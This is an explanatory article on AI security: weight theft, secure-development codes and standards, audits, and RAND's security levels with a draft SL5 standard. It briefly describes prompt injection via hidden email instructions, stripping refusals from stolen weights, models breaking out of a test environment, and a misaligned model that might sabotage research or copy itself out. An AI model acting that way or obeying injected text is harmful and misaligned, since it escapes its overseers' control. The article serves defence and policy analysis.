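# Security measures for AI systems: what secure development, audits and public oversight cost and achieve

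## What is being secured, who has duties, and how the costs are counted

AI security is the protection of AI systems, and of the companies and computers behind them, against theft, tampering and misuse. Early researchers worked on narrow problems, such as how small changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it, or how attackers corrupt the data a model learns from. The field grew when companies began to sell general-purpose language models, which write software, answer questions and, as "agents", carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that now includes guarding the models themselves, testing whether they make cyberattacks easier, setting security standards, and containing agents that might act against the machines they run on.

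Security differs from safety, though the same rules often cover both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety" to mean that a system avoids causing significant harm, whether by accident or through misuse, and "security" to mean that it is protected against unauthorised access, copying, manipulation or disruption. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice has failed at safety even if no one has gained unauthorised access to it. Most of the rules and proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

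### What can be attacked, and by whom

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are arguably the most valuable target. Gekker and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without repeating that work. The thief can also remove the model's refusals, many of which are encoded in the weights. Researchers have done this with relatively few extra training examples while leaving the model's abilities intact.

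Attackers can also poison training data so that the model learns faulty behaviour. Research code and unpublished methods are trade secrets, and US prosecutors have won the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages on AI hardware and software to benefit China. User data and login details attract ordinary criminals. In March 2026, malware entered LiteLLM, an open-source tool that applications use to call language models, through a compromised software component. It harvested login data from connected systems, as Apostol reported in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*. An attacker can change what a model does without stealing it. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system will read. A criminal group could use this to take over an AI agent at a company and keep access to the company's network.

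The attackers range from lone criminals to states with billion-dollar budgets, and the strongest also use methods other than hacking. For example, North Korean operatives have taken remote IT jobs at US companies under stolen identities. RAND, a US research organisation, defines each of its security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that level should stop.

### Building, being checked, disclosing

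The developer has a continuing duty to build securely, which covers design, suppliers, code, staff access and maintenance. Most of this work happens out of public view. A duty to be checked requires the developer to let auditors and regulators examine the work, and they have costs of their own. A duty to disclose requires the developer to publish a safety framework (its account of how it finds and manages severe risks) or to send an authority an incident report after a theft or serious failure. Employees and independent researchers also disclose information, sometimes against the company's wishes, which is why some laws protect them.

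These duties depend on one another. Brundage and colleagues point out that confirming a company's claim is worth little if the company claims only that it "thought about safety" before a release. Disclosure rules give auditors something specific to check, and auditors can examine what a company cannot safely publish. Whistleblower protection makes a false statement riskier for the company, because staff who know it is false can report it.

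### Audits, evaluations, certificates and inspections

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and a developer can run one on its own model. An audit checks an organisation's claims and practices against a stated standard. Suppose a company reports that its model rarely helps with cyberattacks. The evaluation is the test that produced this result. An auditor would check whether the company ran that test on the model it released, and whether it left out less flattering results.

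Definitions differ on who may conduct an AI audit. The Australian government's *Terms and definitions* allows an audit to be internal or external. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" only for audits by third parties with deep access to non-public information, and they grade the confidence that such audits justify using four AI Assurance Levels.

Certification has a yes-or-no outcome. *The need for effective AI assurance* (UK government, 2021) defines it as an independent body attesting that a product, organisation or person has met objective standards. Accreditation confirms that the certifiers are competent. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* lists certification, testing and inspection among the activities that give assurance about a product before it enters the market. That timing suits products that stay the same after sale better than language models,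 which developers keep changing after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two government inspectors full-time at every operating reactor site, and Gekker and colleagues offer this arrangement as a possible model for AI companies. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, who can pay higher salaries and expand faster than a government agency, and who spread power more widely. A weakness of private auditing is that the audited company usually pays the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

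### Six kinds of cost

The most visible cost is the money spent on security staff, hardware, auditors and legal advice. Audits that aim for higher confidence cost more because the auditor takes less on trust and verifies more directly. Protection against foreign intelligence services benefits a whole country, but one company pays for it. Gekker and colleagues therefore expect firms to spend too little on it, and they argue for public funding.

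When security measures cause delays, developers lose research time and users wait longer for better products. After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI said it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity", as Conger reported in *Autonomous Threat*.

Lost function is the useful work that a safeguard prevents, often by mistakenly blocking harmless requests (false refusals). For example, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in to its own systems, safeguards on proprietary models blocked its requests, and it used a Chinese model instead, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

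Audits and public disclosure can both expose secrets. A thorough auditor may need model internals, training records and interviews with staff, and each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. Publishing details of a defence can also help someone defeat it. Holding the audit on company premises under a strict confidentiality agreement reduces the risk of a leak, but the public then has to rely on the auditor's word.

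Compliance favors large firms because much of its cost is fixed. A security team or a yearly audit takes a far bigger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's, and where government buyers ask for audited suppliers, the firm that can afford the audit wins the contract. Voluntary schemes can instead favor careless developers. Brundage and colleagues note that under such schemes a careful developer pays for its precautions, while a careless one makes similar claims and spends less.

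The last cost is false assurance, the confidence created by a check that did not examine what mattered. LiteLLM is a disputed example. Before the March attack, its website advertised two common security credentials, SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. An anonymous post had accused Delve, the compliance company that handled the certification, of faking reports. TechInformed reported that Delve denied this and said independent licensed auditors issue all final reports. LiteLLM announced that it would seek certification again. The attack does not show whether reports were faked, since even a genuine certificate of a company's procedures cannot guarantee that every outside component is uncompromised. But a customer who read the certificate as such a guarantee was worse informed than one who had seen no certificate. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap", because the public expects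 an audit to rule out fraud when the auditor's mandate is narrower.

### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

A company that spends heavily on security and sees no theft may have stopped its attackers, had none, or missed one that got in. Prevented attacks seldom leave a record that can be counted.

Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, reports how intrusions were detected in its yearly *M-Trends 2026* (2026). In its 2025 cases, victims noticed the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, heard from an outside party 34% of the time, and heard from the attackers 14% of the time. The median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before, whereas Gekker and colleagues say an insider could steal years of AI research in minutes. These figures probably make defenders look better than they are, because they include only break-ins that somebody eventually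 noticed. They are also least informative about the thieves who matter most for model weights. Mandiant observed that sophisticated espionage groups and insiders tried to stay hidden for as long as possible, whereas extortionists announce themselves to get paid.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that we can observe that a system is insecure, by watching someone break it, but no observation can show that a system is secure. One successful attack therefore refutes the claim that a measure is enough, but nothing can refute the claim that a measure is necessary, because a critic would have to show that some system is secure without it. Herley's later summary, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, describes the result as a ratchet, in which there are many ways to argue for adding a countermeasure but no observation that justifies removing one. If he is right, security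 costs tend to accumulate whether or not each measure is worthwhile.

Researchers can still gather partial evidence. Red-teaming, an authorised attempt to break in, shows whether a defence stops a particular attack by a particular team, though no commercial red team can fully imitate the best-resourced states. Researchers could also compare companies' audit results with their later incidents, one of the studies that Gekker and colleagues say the field still needs.

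### What experts rank first

Without such measurements, anyone deciding where to spend must lean on expert judgement. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues published a ranking drawn from more than 20 experts in industry, government and civil society. They held five scoping interviews and drew up about 60 possible projects. Fourteen workshop participants then added to the list and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven further experts estimated the effort each would take, and the research team searched public sources for efforts already under way. The team combined the results as follows:

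cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Effort" here covers money, organisational difficulty and coordination. The "+ 1" stands for the new project, which shares the credit equally with whatever already exists.

The two lists are very different. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranks first for importance, while a public library of security guidance ranks first for cost-effectiveness despite its low importance score.

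| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government threat intelligence for AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Standing organisation for sharing incident information | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Auditing protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Recommendations for reporting incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |
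| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public library of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Auditing protocols rank seventh on the published importance list and have the second-highest cost-effectiveness score overall. The published cost-effectiveness list omits them, apparently because the team wanted 18 distinct priorities and auditing was already on the importance list. The score applies to writing the protocols, which is far cheaper than auditing every large developer every year.

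Incident sharing ranks second on importance and sixth on cost-effectiveness, but the entry combines three projects. The importance rank comes from governments passing threat intelligence to AI companies, while the cost-effectiveness rank comes from the much smaller task of drafting recommendations for how organisations should report incidents to one another. A permanent body to run the exchange scored only 0.08, so the combined entry overstates how cost-effective the most ambitious parts of incident sharing are.

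Small differences in rank mean little. Before averaging, the team converted the scores 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide. With 14 raters, one person moving from a 4 to a 5 raises a project's average by about 6.4 points, more than the gap between first and fifth place. The experts also disagreed about auditing more than about the average project. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier survey with more participants, *Expert Survey*, in which 53 experts rated subsets of 105 research areas and separately judged how much progress $10 million could buy in each.

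Several authors stand to gain from the ranking. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, evaluation and auditing to AI companies and governments. Two of the three co-founded the company and hold equity in it. The disclosure statement says that some of the recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market, including auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications, which rank second and third by raw cost-effectiveness. Irregular's researchers helped design the method. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for overseeing agents. RAND had independent reviewers check the method and recommendations specifically for bias.

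Workshop participants and outside scorers supplied the figures for importance and effort, which limits the research team's influence. But the team counted the existing efforts and could see only public ones, and much auditing of AI companies takes place under private contracts. Each effort the team missed inflates the score. Where it found no efforts, missing just one would have doubled the score.

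## Guidelines for building AI systems securely

Secure development means building security in from the start instead of adding it afterwards. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out what this involves in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Agencies from 16 other countries co-published the guidelines, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed. The guidelines are now mainly of historical interest, because later codes and standards adopted their structure and much of their wording. They also cover only briefly AI that takes actions, such as changing files, which has since become common.

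The main principle of these voluntary guidelines is that providers should take responsibility for their customers' security. A company that buys an AI component usually cannot see enough of it to judge the risks. NCSC and CISA therefore ask the provider to make the safest settings the default and to tell customers about any risk it could not remove.

### One task from each stage

The guidelines divide the work into design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

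A central design task is threat modelling, in which the team works out who might attack the system, how, and what damage they could do. Suppose an assistant reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. An attacker could use prompt injection, sending an email with hidden instructions to refund a purchase that never happened. To reduce this risk, the team might cap refunds or have an employee approve them. The team then records the decision so that others can revisit it when the system or the threat changes.

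During development, the team checks components it did not make. A downloaded model needs the same caution as a downloaded program, because loading some model files can run hidden code. NCSC and CISA recommend scanning these files and opening them in an isolated environment. They also recommend that developers require suppliers to meet the developers' own security standards and have a replacement ready for any component a critical system depends on.

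The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners (2023) advise developers to publish a cryptographic hash of each model file at deployment. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint. A customer whose copy produces the same hash therefore knows that nobody altered the file on the way. The hash gives no protection against earlier tampering, such as poisoning of the training data, because the poisoned model's file would still match its published hash.

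Once the system is running, the operator logs its inputs and monitors its outputs for sudden or gradual changes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise treating a major change to the data, model or prompts as a new version, which means testing the system again.

The agencies concede that all this "requires significant resources" throughout a system's life, but argue that it prevents costly redesigns later. They don't estimate the cost or the savings.

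### From guidelines to a European standard

The UK government turned the guidelines into a more formal document, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). It contains 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, the secure disposal of old models and data. It also assigns each task to "developers", who create or adapt a model or system; "system operators", who put it to use; or "data custodians", who control the data. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, although all of it is voluntary.

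Some provisions are much more specific than the 2023 advice. For example, developers should record the web address of each page they collect for training and the time they collected it. If someone later reports that attackers poisoned a website, the developer can check whether the poisoned pages were in its training data.

The testing provisions became less specific during drafting. According to the UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025), some respondents found the original rules too prescriptive and noted that no agreed international framework for red-teaming existed. The government reduced the rules to a requirement to test before deployment and a recommendation to use independent testers. A firm can therefore say it follows the code whether it spends an afternoon or a month on testing.

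The government then took its text to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI (2025) published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, which breaks the 13 principles into 72 items that an organisation can track. In December it adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a full European standard, EN 304 223. The wording is nearly identical to the UK code's. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The UK government has said it will update its code to match.

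That deadline applied to the standards bodies, but companies can still ignore the standard unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. Governments may eventually pass such a law. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* points to an earlier ETSI standard for smart devices, which Australia used as the basis for security rules that became mandatory in March 2026. ETSI also relates the roles in its AI standard to those in the EU's AI Act, which imposes its own legal duties.

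In June 2026 ETSI added requirements for the data centres and cloud platforms that run AI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), a platform should prevent customers who share a chip from accessing each other's work. It should also support a "Model Bill of Materials", a verifiable record of how a developer built and trained a model. Small firms can look for these protections when choosing a cloud provider, since few could build them themselves.

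### NIST's unfinished guidance

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes these guidelines. Its general framework for secure software covers preparing the organisation, protecting the code, releasing software with few flaws and responding to the flaws that remain. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends this framework to AI. Organisations outside the government may use the extension voluntarily. It covers building models and integrating them into other software, but not deploying or running the resulting systems.

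Booth and colleagues say ordinary software practices fit AI imperfectly. Developers have good tools for tracking every change to source code and rebuilding a program from it, but a model's final weights emerge only from training, and it is hard to trace everything that shaped them. Booth and colleagues recommend that developers secure the parts they can track fully, do what they can for the rest, and record which parts remain uncovered.

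NIST is also revising the underlying framework. It released a draft in December 2025 and planned to finish by 31 March 2026, but in mid-April its page on the *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) still listed the old version as final.

A more detailed project has moved slowly. NIST maintains a large catalogue of security controls, and an "overlay" adapts that catalogue to one kind of system. NIST plans AI overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. It aimed to issue the first draft for public comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an outline of the predictive AI overlay, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), and asked for comments by mid-February. As of its latest update on 20 October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays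 for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed only that outline and an earlier concept paper. The update mainly changed the project's name, because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

A developer in late 2026 can follow a UK code, a European standard and a NIST profile, all finished and all voluntary for private companies. The US has not yet published even a draft of its guidance on agents, which are arguably the systems that need it most.

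### A small firm that builds on another company's model

A hypothetical twelve-person company sells an email assistant to dental practices. The assistant uses a large AI company's model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another over the internet. Under the UK code, the small firm is a developer because it adapts a model into a product. If it also runs the assistant for its customers, it is a system operator too and has both sets of duties, although the AI company knows most about the model.

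The table sorts the main tasks in the UK government's code by what the firm could do alone.

| Task | What the firm can do itself | What it needs from the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Check suppliers | Assess the risks of each outside component | Evidence that the AI company follows the code |
| Limit permissions | Give the assistant only the access it needs | Little or nothing |
| Test before launch | Attack its own product; repeat evaluations of the model | Help with testing, and the AI company's own results |
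| Inform customers | Explain the assistant's limits and likely failures | Where the AI company stores customer data and how it uses them |
| Keep the system updated | Install fixes and test again after major changes | The fixes, notice of them, and early access to new versions |
| Watch for attacks | Log what users and the system do, and study the logs | Any information about the model's internal state |

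The difficulty is clearest in supplier checks. The code requires the firm to investigate an outside provider and recommends that it ensure the provider follows the code. A firm of twelve people cannot inspect a frontier developer's offices or training records. It can read the developer's published documents and any audit reports, but must then decide whether to believe them.

The AI company's own duties vary in strength. It "shall" explain how it uses data and supply security fixes where possible, but it only "should" share test findings or offer early access to new versions. Booth and colleagues suggest a contract that names who is responsible for each practice and how each party will prove it has done its part. A large customer might negotiate such a contract, but a small firm will probably have to accept the AI company's standard terms.

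The division of work also matters after an attack. The code requires the dental assistant's makers to write and test an incident plan, but some of the evidence may be on the AI company's computers. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop stressed the need for access to useful evidence and a clear division of responsibilities among vendors. NIST plans to update its incident guidance accordingly.

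### Staff time and money

Neither the UK code nor the ETSI standard includes time or cost estimates for any of these tasks. Some are mostly one-off, such as drafting a policy for people who report flaws. Others recur, including staff training, reading logs and reviewing the threat model. Retesting is the hardest to plan for, because the AI company decides when to change its model.

The best official evidence on cost comes from the UK consultation, but it is limited. Of the 65 organisations that answered the question, 62% expected the code to have financial implications, 15% expected none and 23% did not know. The government asked those expecting financial implications for supporting data. Thirty-five added some detail, but very few gave figures. Some also worried about finding people with the right skills.

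Fixed costs can weigh heavily on a small firm. If, for example, the work took one employee one day a week, it would use 1.7% of a twelve-person firm's working time but less than 0.02% of a 1,200-person firm's. The true burden might be much higher or lower, and a larger firm would have more systems to protect.

The government replied to worries about cost that a successful attack does more damage than good security costs. This comparison leaves out how likely an attack is and how far the code reduces that likelihood. A precaution pays for itself only if

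yearly cost < reduction in the yearly chance of a successful attack × loss from such an attack

In a hypothetical example, a precaution that costs £20,000 a year against a possible loss of £500,000 saves the firm money on average only if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by more than four percentage points. Nobody has measured how much following the code lowers that chance. The formula also leaves out losses to people outside the firm, such as the dental patients whose emails leak, which is one argument for making some precautions compulsory.

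Some respondents wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately. Others agreed with the government that regulation would burden companies, particularly small ones. Ministers kept the code voluntary and paid for an implementation guide aimed especially at small and medium-sized firms. They also commissioned a study, which found that a significant number of UK suppliers already sell services matching parts of the code. Small firms can therefore buy help, though the government's summary gives no prices.

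There appears to be no official count of the firms that follow the code or the ETSI standard. Ministers cite the 80% of respondents who supported the plan for a code and a global standard. Those respondents chose to respond, many were trade associations, and they were endorsing a proposal, so their support is weak evidence of how many companies now follow either document.

### Would the guidance have stopped the LiteLLM attack?

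The dental assistant might depend on a component like LiteLLM, which picked up login-stealing malware from another compromised component in March 2026. A routine supplier check would probably have approved LiteLLM because it advertised two security credentials. Comparing hashes would not have helped if the malware was already in the package when the developers released it, because the infected file would have matched its published hash.

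Scanning the new version before installing it had a better chance of working. A scanner could have kept the malware out of the firm's systems altogether if it had recognised the malware or detected the package reading files it didn't need, but scanners often miss new malware. The relevant practice for LiteLLM's own developers was monitoring their suppliers, which would have worked only if they had noticed the compromised component before passing it on.

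Restricting access is more dependable because it limits the damage even when nobody recognises the attack. If the firm had run LiteLLM in isolation, without access to patient emails or the passwords of other systems, the malware would have found little to steal. It could still have taken the key to a paid model account, because a tool needs that key to call the model. An up-to-date inventory would have shown which machines had the bad version and which passwords to change.

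The 2023 guidelines tell developers to include automatic updates by default so that customers receive security fixes quickly. This advice could have made things worse, because automatic updates deliver malware just as quickly once an attacker gets into a trusted package. Waiting a few days before installing a release gives others time to discover a problem, but leaves known flaws open for longer. The guidelines do not explain how to choose between these risks.

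### Machine-checked proofs are getting cheaper

The 2023 guidelines recommend using, where possible, programming methods that eliminate whole classes of flaws. The most rigorous such method is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Unlike testing, which checks only some inputs, a proof covers every input within its stated limits.

Formally verifying a program takes three steps. Someone first states a property in precise logical terms, for instance that the program never reads memory outside the area set aside for it. Someone then writes a proof that the code has this property. Finally, a small program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof. Users do not have to trust the proof's author, because the checker rejects faulty steps whether an expert or an AI model wrote them. They still have to trust the checker and make sure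 that the property is the one they care about.

Writing proofs has taken too much work for most software. The best-known example, the operating system kernel seL4, took 20 person-years to verify. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware. In October 2026 Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, the shared packages of code used to build other programs. In some cases Claude first found and fixed bugs that would have made the property false.

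The two efforts are not directly comparable because the seL4 team proved that the kernel's code does what a full description of its behaviour requires, while the new proofs cover selected properties. One proof, for a RISC-V library, shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error if they run as a single thread (one sequence of instructions) and the input stays below a set size. Dividing 20 years by 123 libraries therefore would not measure how far the cost has fallen. The project is still strong evidence that the cost is falling, since covering so many libraries by hand would have taken years of scarce expert labour.

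The RISC-V result does not extend to larger inputs or multithreaded programs. When developers change proven code, someone has to check that the proof still holds and repair it if it does not. A proof about a library also does not cover a language model that the library helps to run. Nobody knows how to state "never obeys a malicious email" precisely enough to prove it about a model with billions of learned parameters, so these proofs cannot yet rule out prompt injection.

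A proof of memory safety would not have stopped the LiteLLM malware either, because a program can read passwords and send them to a thief without any memory errors. To rule that out, someone would have to prove a different property, for example that the package sends data only to approved addresses. Each customer would also have to confirm that the proof applied to the exact version it was about to install.

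## Protecting model weights from theft

General guidelines leave each developer to decide which attackers it should be able to stop. For model weights, that decision largely determines the cost of protection, because possible thieves range from hobbyists to foreign intelligence services. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives companies and governments a common scale for discussing the decision. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials, and collected examples of past attacks.

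RAND focused on weights because a thief who has them avoids paying for training and needs little else to use the model. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. A company also cannot take back a leaked model. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

### 38 attack routes and five classes of attacker

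Many of RAND's 38 attack routes are mundane. Thieves can guess passwords, exploit flaws in outdated software, bribe an employee or get an accomplice hired. They can plant a $180 USB cable that gives them remote control of a device. States can also read the faint radio signals that computers give off, or send soldiers to seize the building. The researchers included a route if they found a real-world example, if most experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for secret cases.

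Defences against one method of theft often don't protect against another. Strong encryption of the main copy of the weights doesn't help if someone leaves a spare copy on a poorly protected server.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their skills, time, money and existing access, and matches a security level to each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of what the level adds |
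|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
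| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Insiders belong with the crime syndicates even though they have far less money, because they already have access to the company's systems.

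The experts rated how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company. RAND then put each measure in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. Only states could feasibly use eight of the routes, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore those eight.

The scores are rough averages of opinion, since nobody can count secret operations. They also describe a single attempt. If each attempt had, say, an independent 5% chance of success, a state that tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

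SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, and the experts largely agreed on them. From SL3 upwards, defenders must assume the attacker already has some access, so staff work with the weights only through simple software interfaces that make copying difficult. At SL4, defenders stop trusting ordinary software at critical points and build the protections into hardware. In confidential computing, for example, a chip keeps data encrypted except while processing it in a protected area. SL5 disconnects the weights from the outside world, apart from copies in use for customers. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

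The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, a limit that others considered unnecessary or impractical.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They wrote it as an overlay on NIST's catalogue of security controls and covered only measures that take years to prepare. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing but note that this does not imply endorsement.

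The assumed attacker is the strongest on RAND's scale. It has about 1,000 experts with skills years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion, and years to work. The main intended customer is a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, which makes strict isolation easier to accept.

The company would run its research on an "SL5 network" with no connection to any outside network. The network could link several buildings, and traffic between them would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product would not expose the traffic.

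Within the SL5 network, only computers in "weight enclaves" could use the protected weights directly. Each enclave would have to be in a single building, and its computers could run only code that the company had tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers, and AI models that carry out research, would have to try out less-tested code elsewhere on the network.

The buildings would resemble the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. They would have no windows unless safety codes require them, and staff would enter through small chambers with interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones would be banned. Metal shielding around the racks would cut escaping radio signals to about a ten-billionth of their power.

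The chips would have to keep the weights secret even from the computers that house them. Thiergart and colleagues say that current commercial chips fall short of this, and that the makers do not claim that the chips can withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations, each harmless alone, to leak data. One possible remedy is for the chip to check the order of operations, but nobody has shown that this would work for all the tasks an AI company needs.

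Training data and other files would still have to enter the isolated network. The company would hold them in a separate area, scan them for hidden attacks and have people review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network. Isolation can help contain such a model. Containment was also a concern in OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026.

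### How long a bandwidth limit delays a thief

Suppose an attacker gets past these defences and controls a computer inside an enclave. The last barrier is a piece of hardware that limits how fast data can leave. It relies on the fact that weights are huge while many useful outputs, such as text, are small:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ outgoing rate

Thiergart and colleagues let each company set the rate limit, so the figures here are only illustrative. If the weights take up 2 terabytes (2 trillion bytes) and the limit is 1 megabyte (1 million bytes) a second, copying them takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

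| Outgoing limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years |

At 1 megabyte a second, the company could still send out more than 150,000 words of plain text every second. A thief who tried to avoid notice by using only a tenth of that capacity would need 231 days to steal the weights.

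But if thieves compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, perhaps with some loss of accuracy, they could copy them in only six days at the full rate of 1 megabyte a second. The median intruder in Mandiant's data went undetected for 14 days, long enough to copy 60% of the uncompressed weights at that rate, and espionage groups try to stay longer. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would leave a safer margin, but the company would have to send out much less data, which it could do by summarising results inside the enclave or removing a model's working notes from its answers.

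RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought they would seriously harm that work without stopping thieves. The disagreement may partly depend on what the model is used for, since a limit that easily accommodates text might be unworkable for a model that produces a lot of video. Thiergart and colleagues accept that companies would need other controls if outputs were not much smaller than the weights.

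### The same limit obstructs training across several sites

When a developer trains one model at several sites, the sites must keep exchanging updates. In a simple arrangement, each update is about as large as the model itself. Sending a 2-terabyte update under the limit of 1 megabyte per second would take 23 days, and a training run may need thousands of exchanges.

Thiergart and colleagues would ban direct network links between enclaves and require any data too large for the limit to travel on encrypted drives. A daily delivery of 2 terabytes would average 23 megabytes a second, far above the limit, but each site would work for a day without new data from the others. They speculate that this might suit some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, but concede that training across several sites may be infeasible. A company might then have to find enough space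 and electricity for its largest training runs in one building, or accept weaker protection during training.

### Vetting staff and requiring two people

A bandwidth limit does not stop an employee from carrying model weights out on a drive. Thiergart and colleagues therefore assign every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company would also interview staff at the two highest levels and their references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

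Obligations also increase with access. Staff at the third level would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth level they would also report their travel, and at the fifth they would accept restrictions on their work after leaving the company. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Any operation on the weights would also need two approvals, at least one from someone at the highest level. A foreign agency would then have to recruit or deceive two people instead of one.

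These rules reduce employees' privacy and may shrink the pool of willing candidates. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-US citizens, or how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. They would let a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings, but they question how much assurance that provides. Outside checks, such as Illinois's yearly audits of frontier developers, are one possible answer.

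### Open questions and a six-month switch

Thiergart and colleagues highlight three uncertainties that could change the design:

- **Vetting.** Private employers can use only the records legally open to them, which may not be enough to expose a foreign agent. Companies may need the government's help.
- **Incoming data.** Nobody can yet reliably detect malicious content from a sophisticated attacker. The draft requires companies to isolate and scan data and to invest in better methods, but a breakthrough may never come.
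- **Long-distance links.** Even several encryption devices in a row might not protect a link between sites against a state. If they cannot, developers would have to rely on physical drives for large transfers.

The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to start operating at SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Those six months cover only the final step, so a company would need suitable buildings and chips well before that period begins, even if it never used them at SL5.

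SL5 may be closer for running models than for training them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that run finished models. RAND now says that such facilities can be built with proven technologies, including "data diodes", which let data pass in only one direction. Users would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The claim is still based on a design, and RAND recommends building prototypes next.

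### What companies do now

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls under ASL-3, a company standard meant for its more capable models. Two people must approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also set preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the computers that hold the weights.

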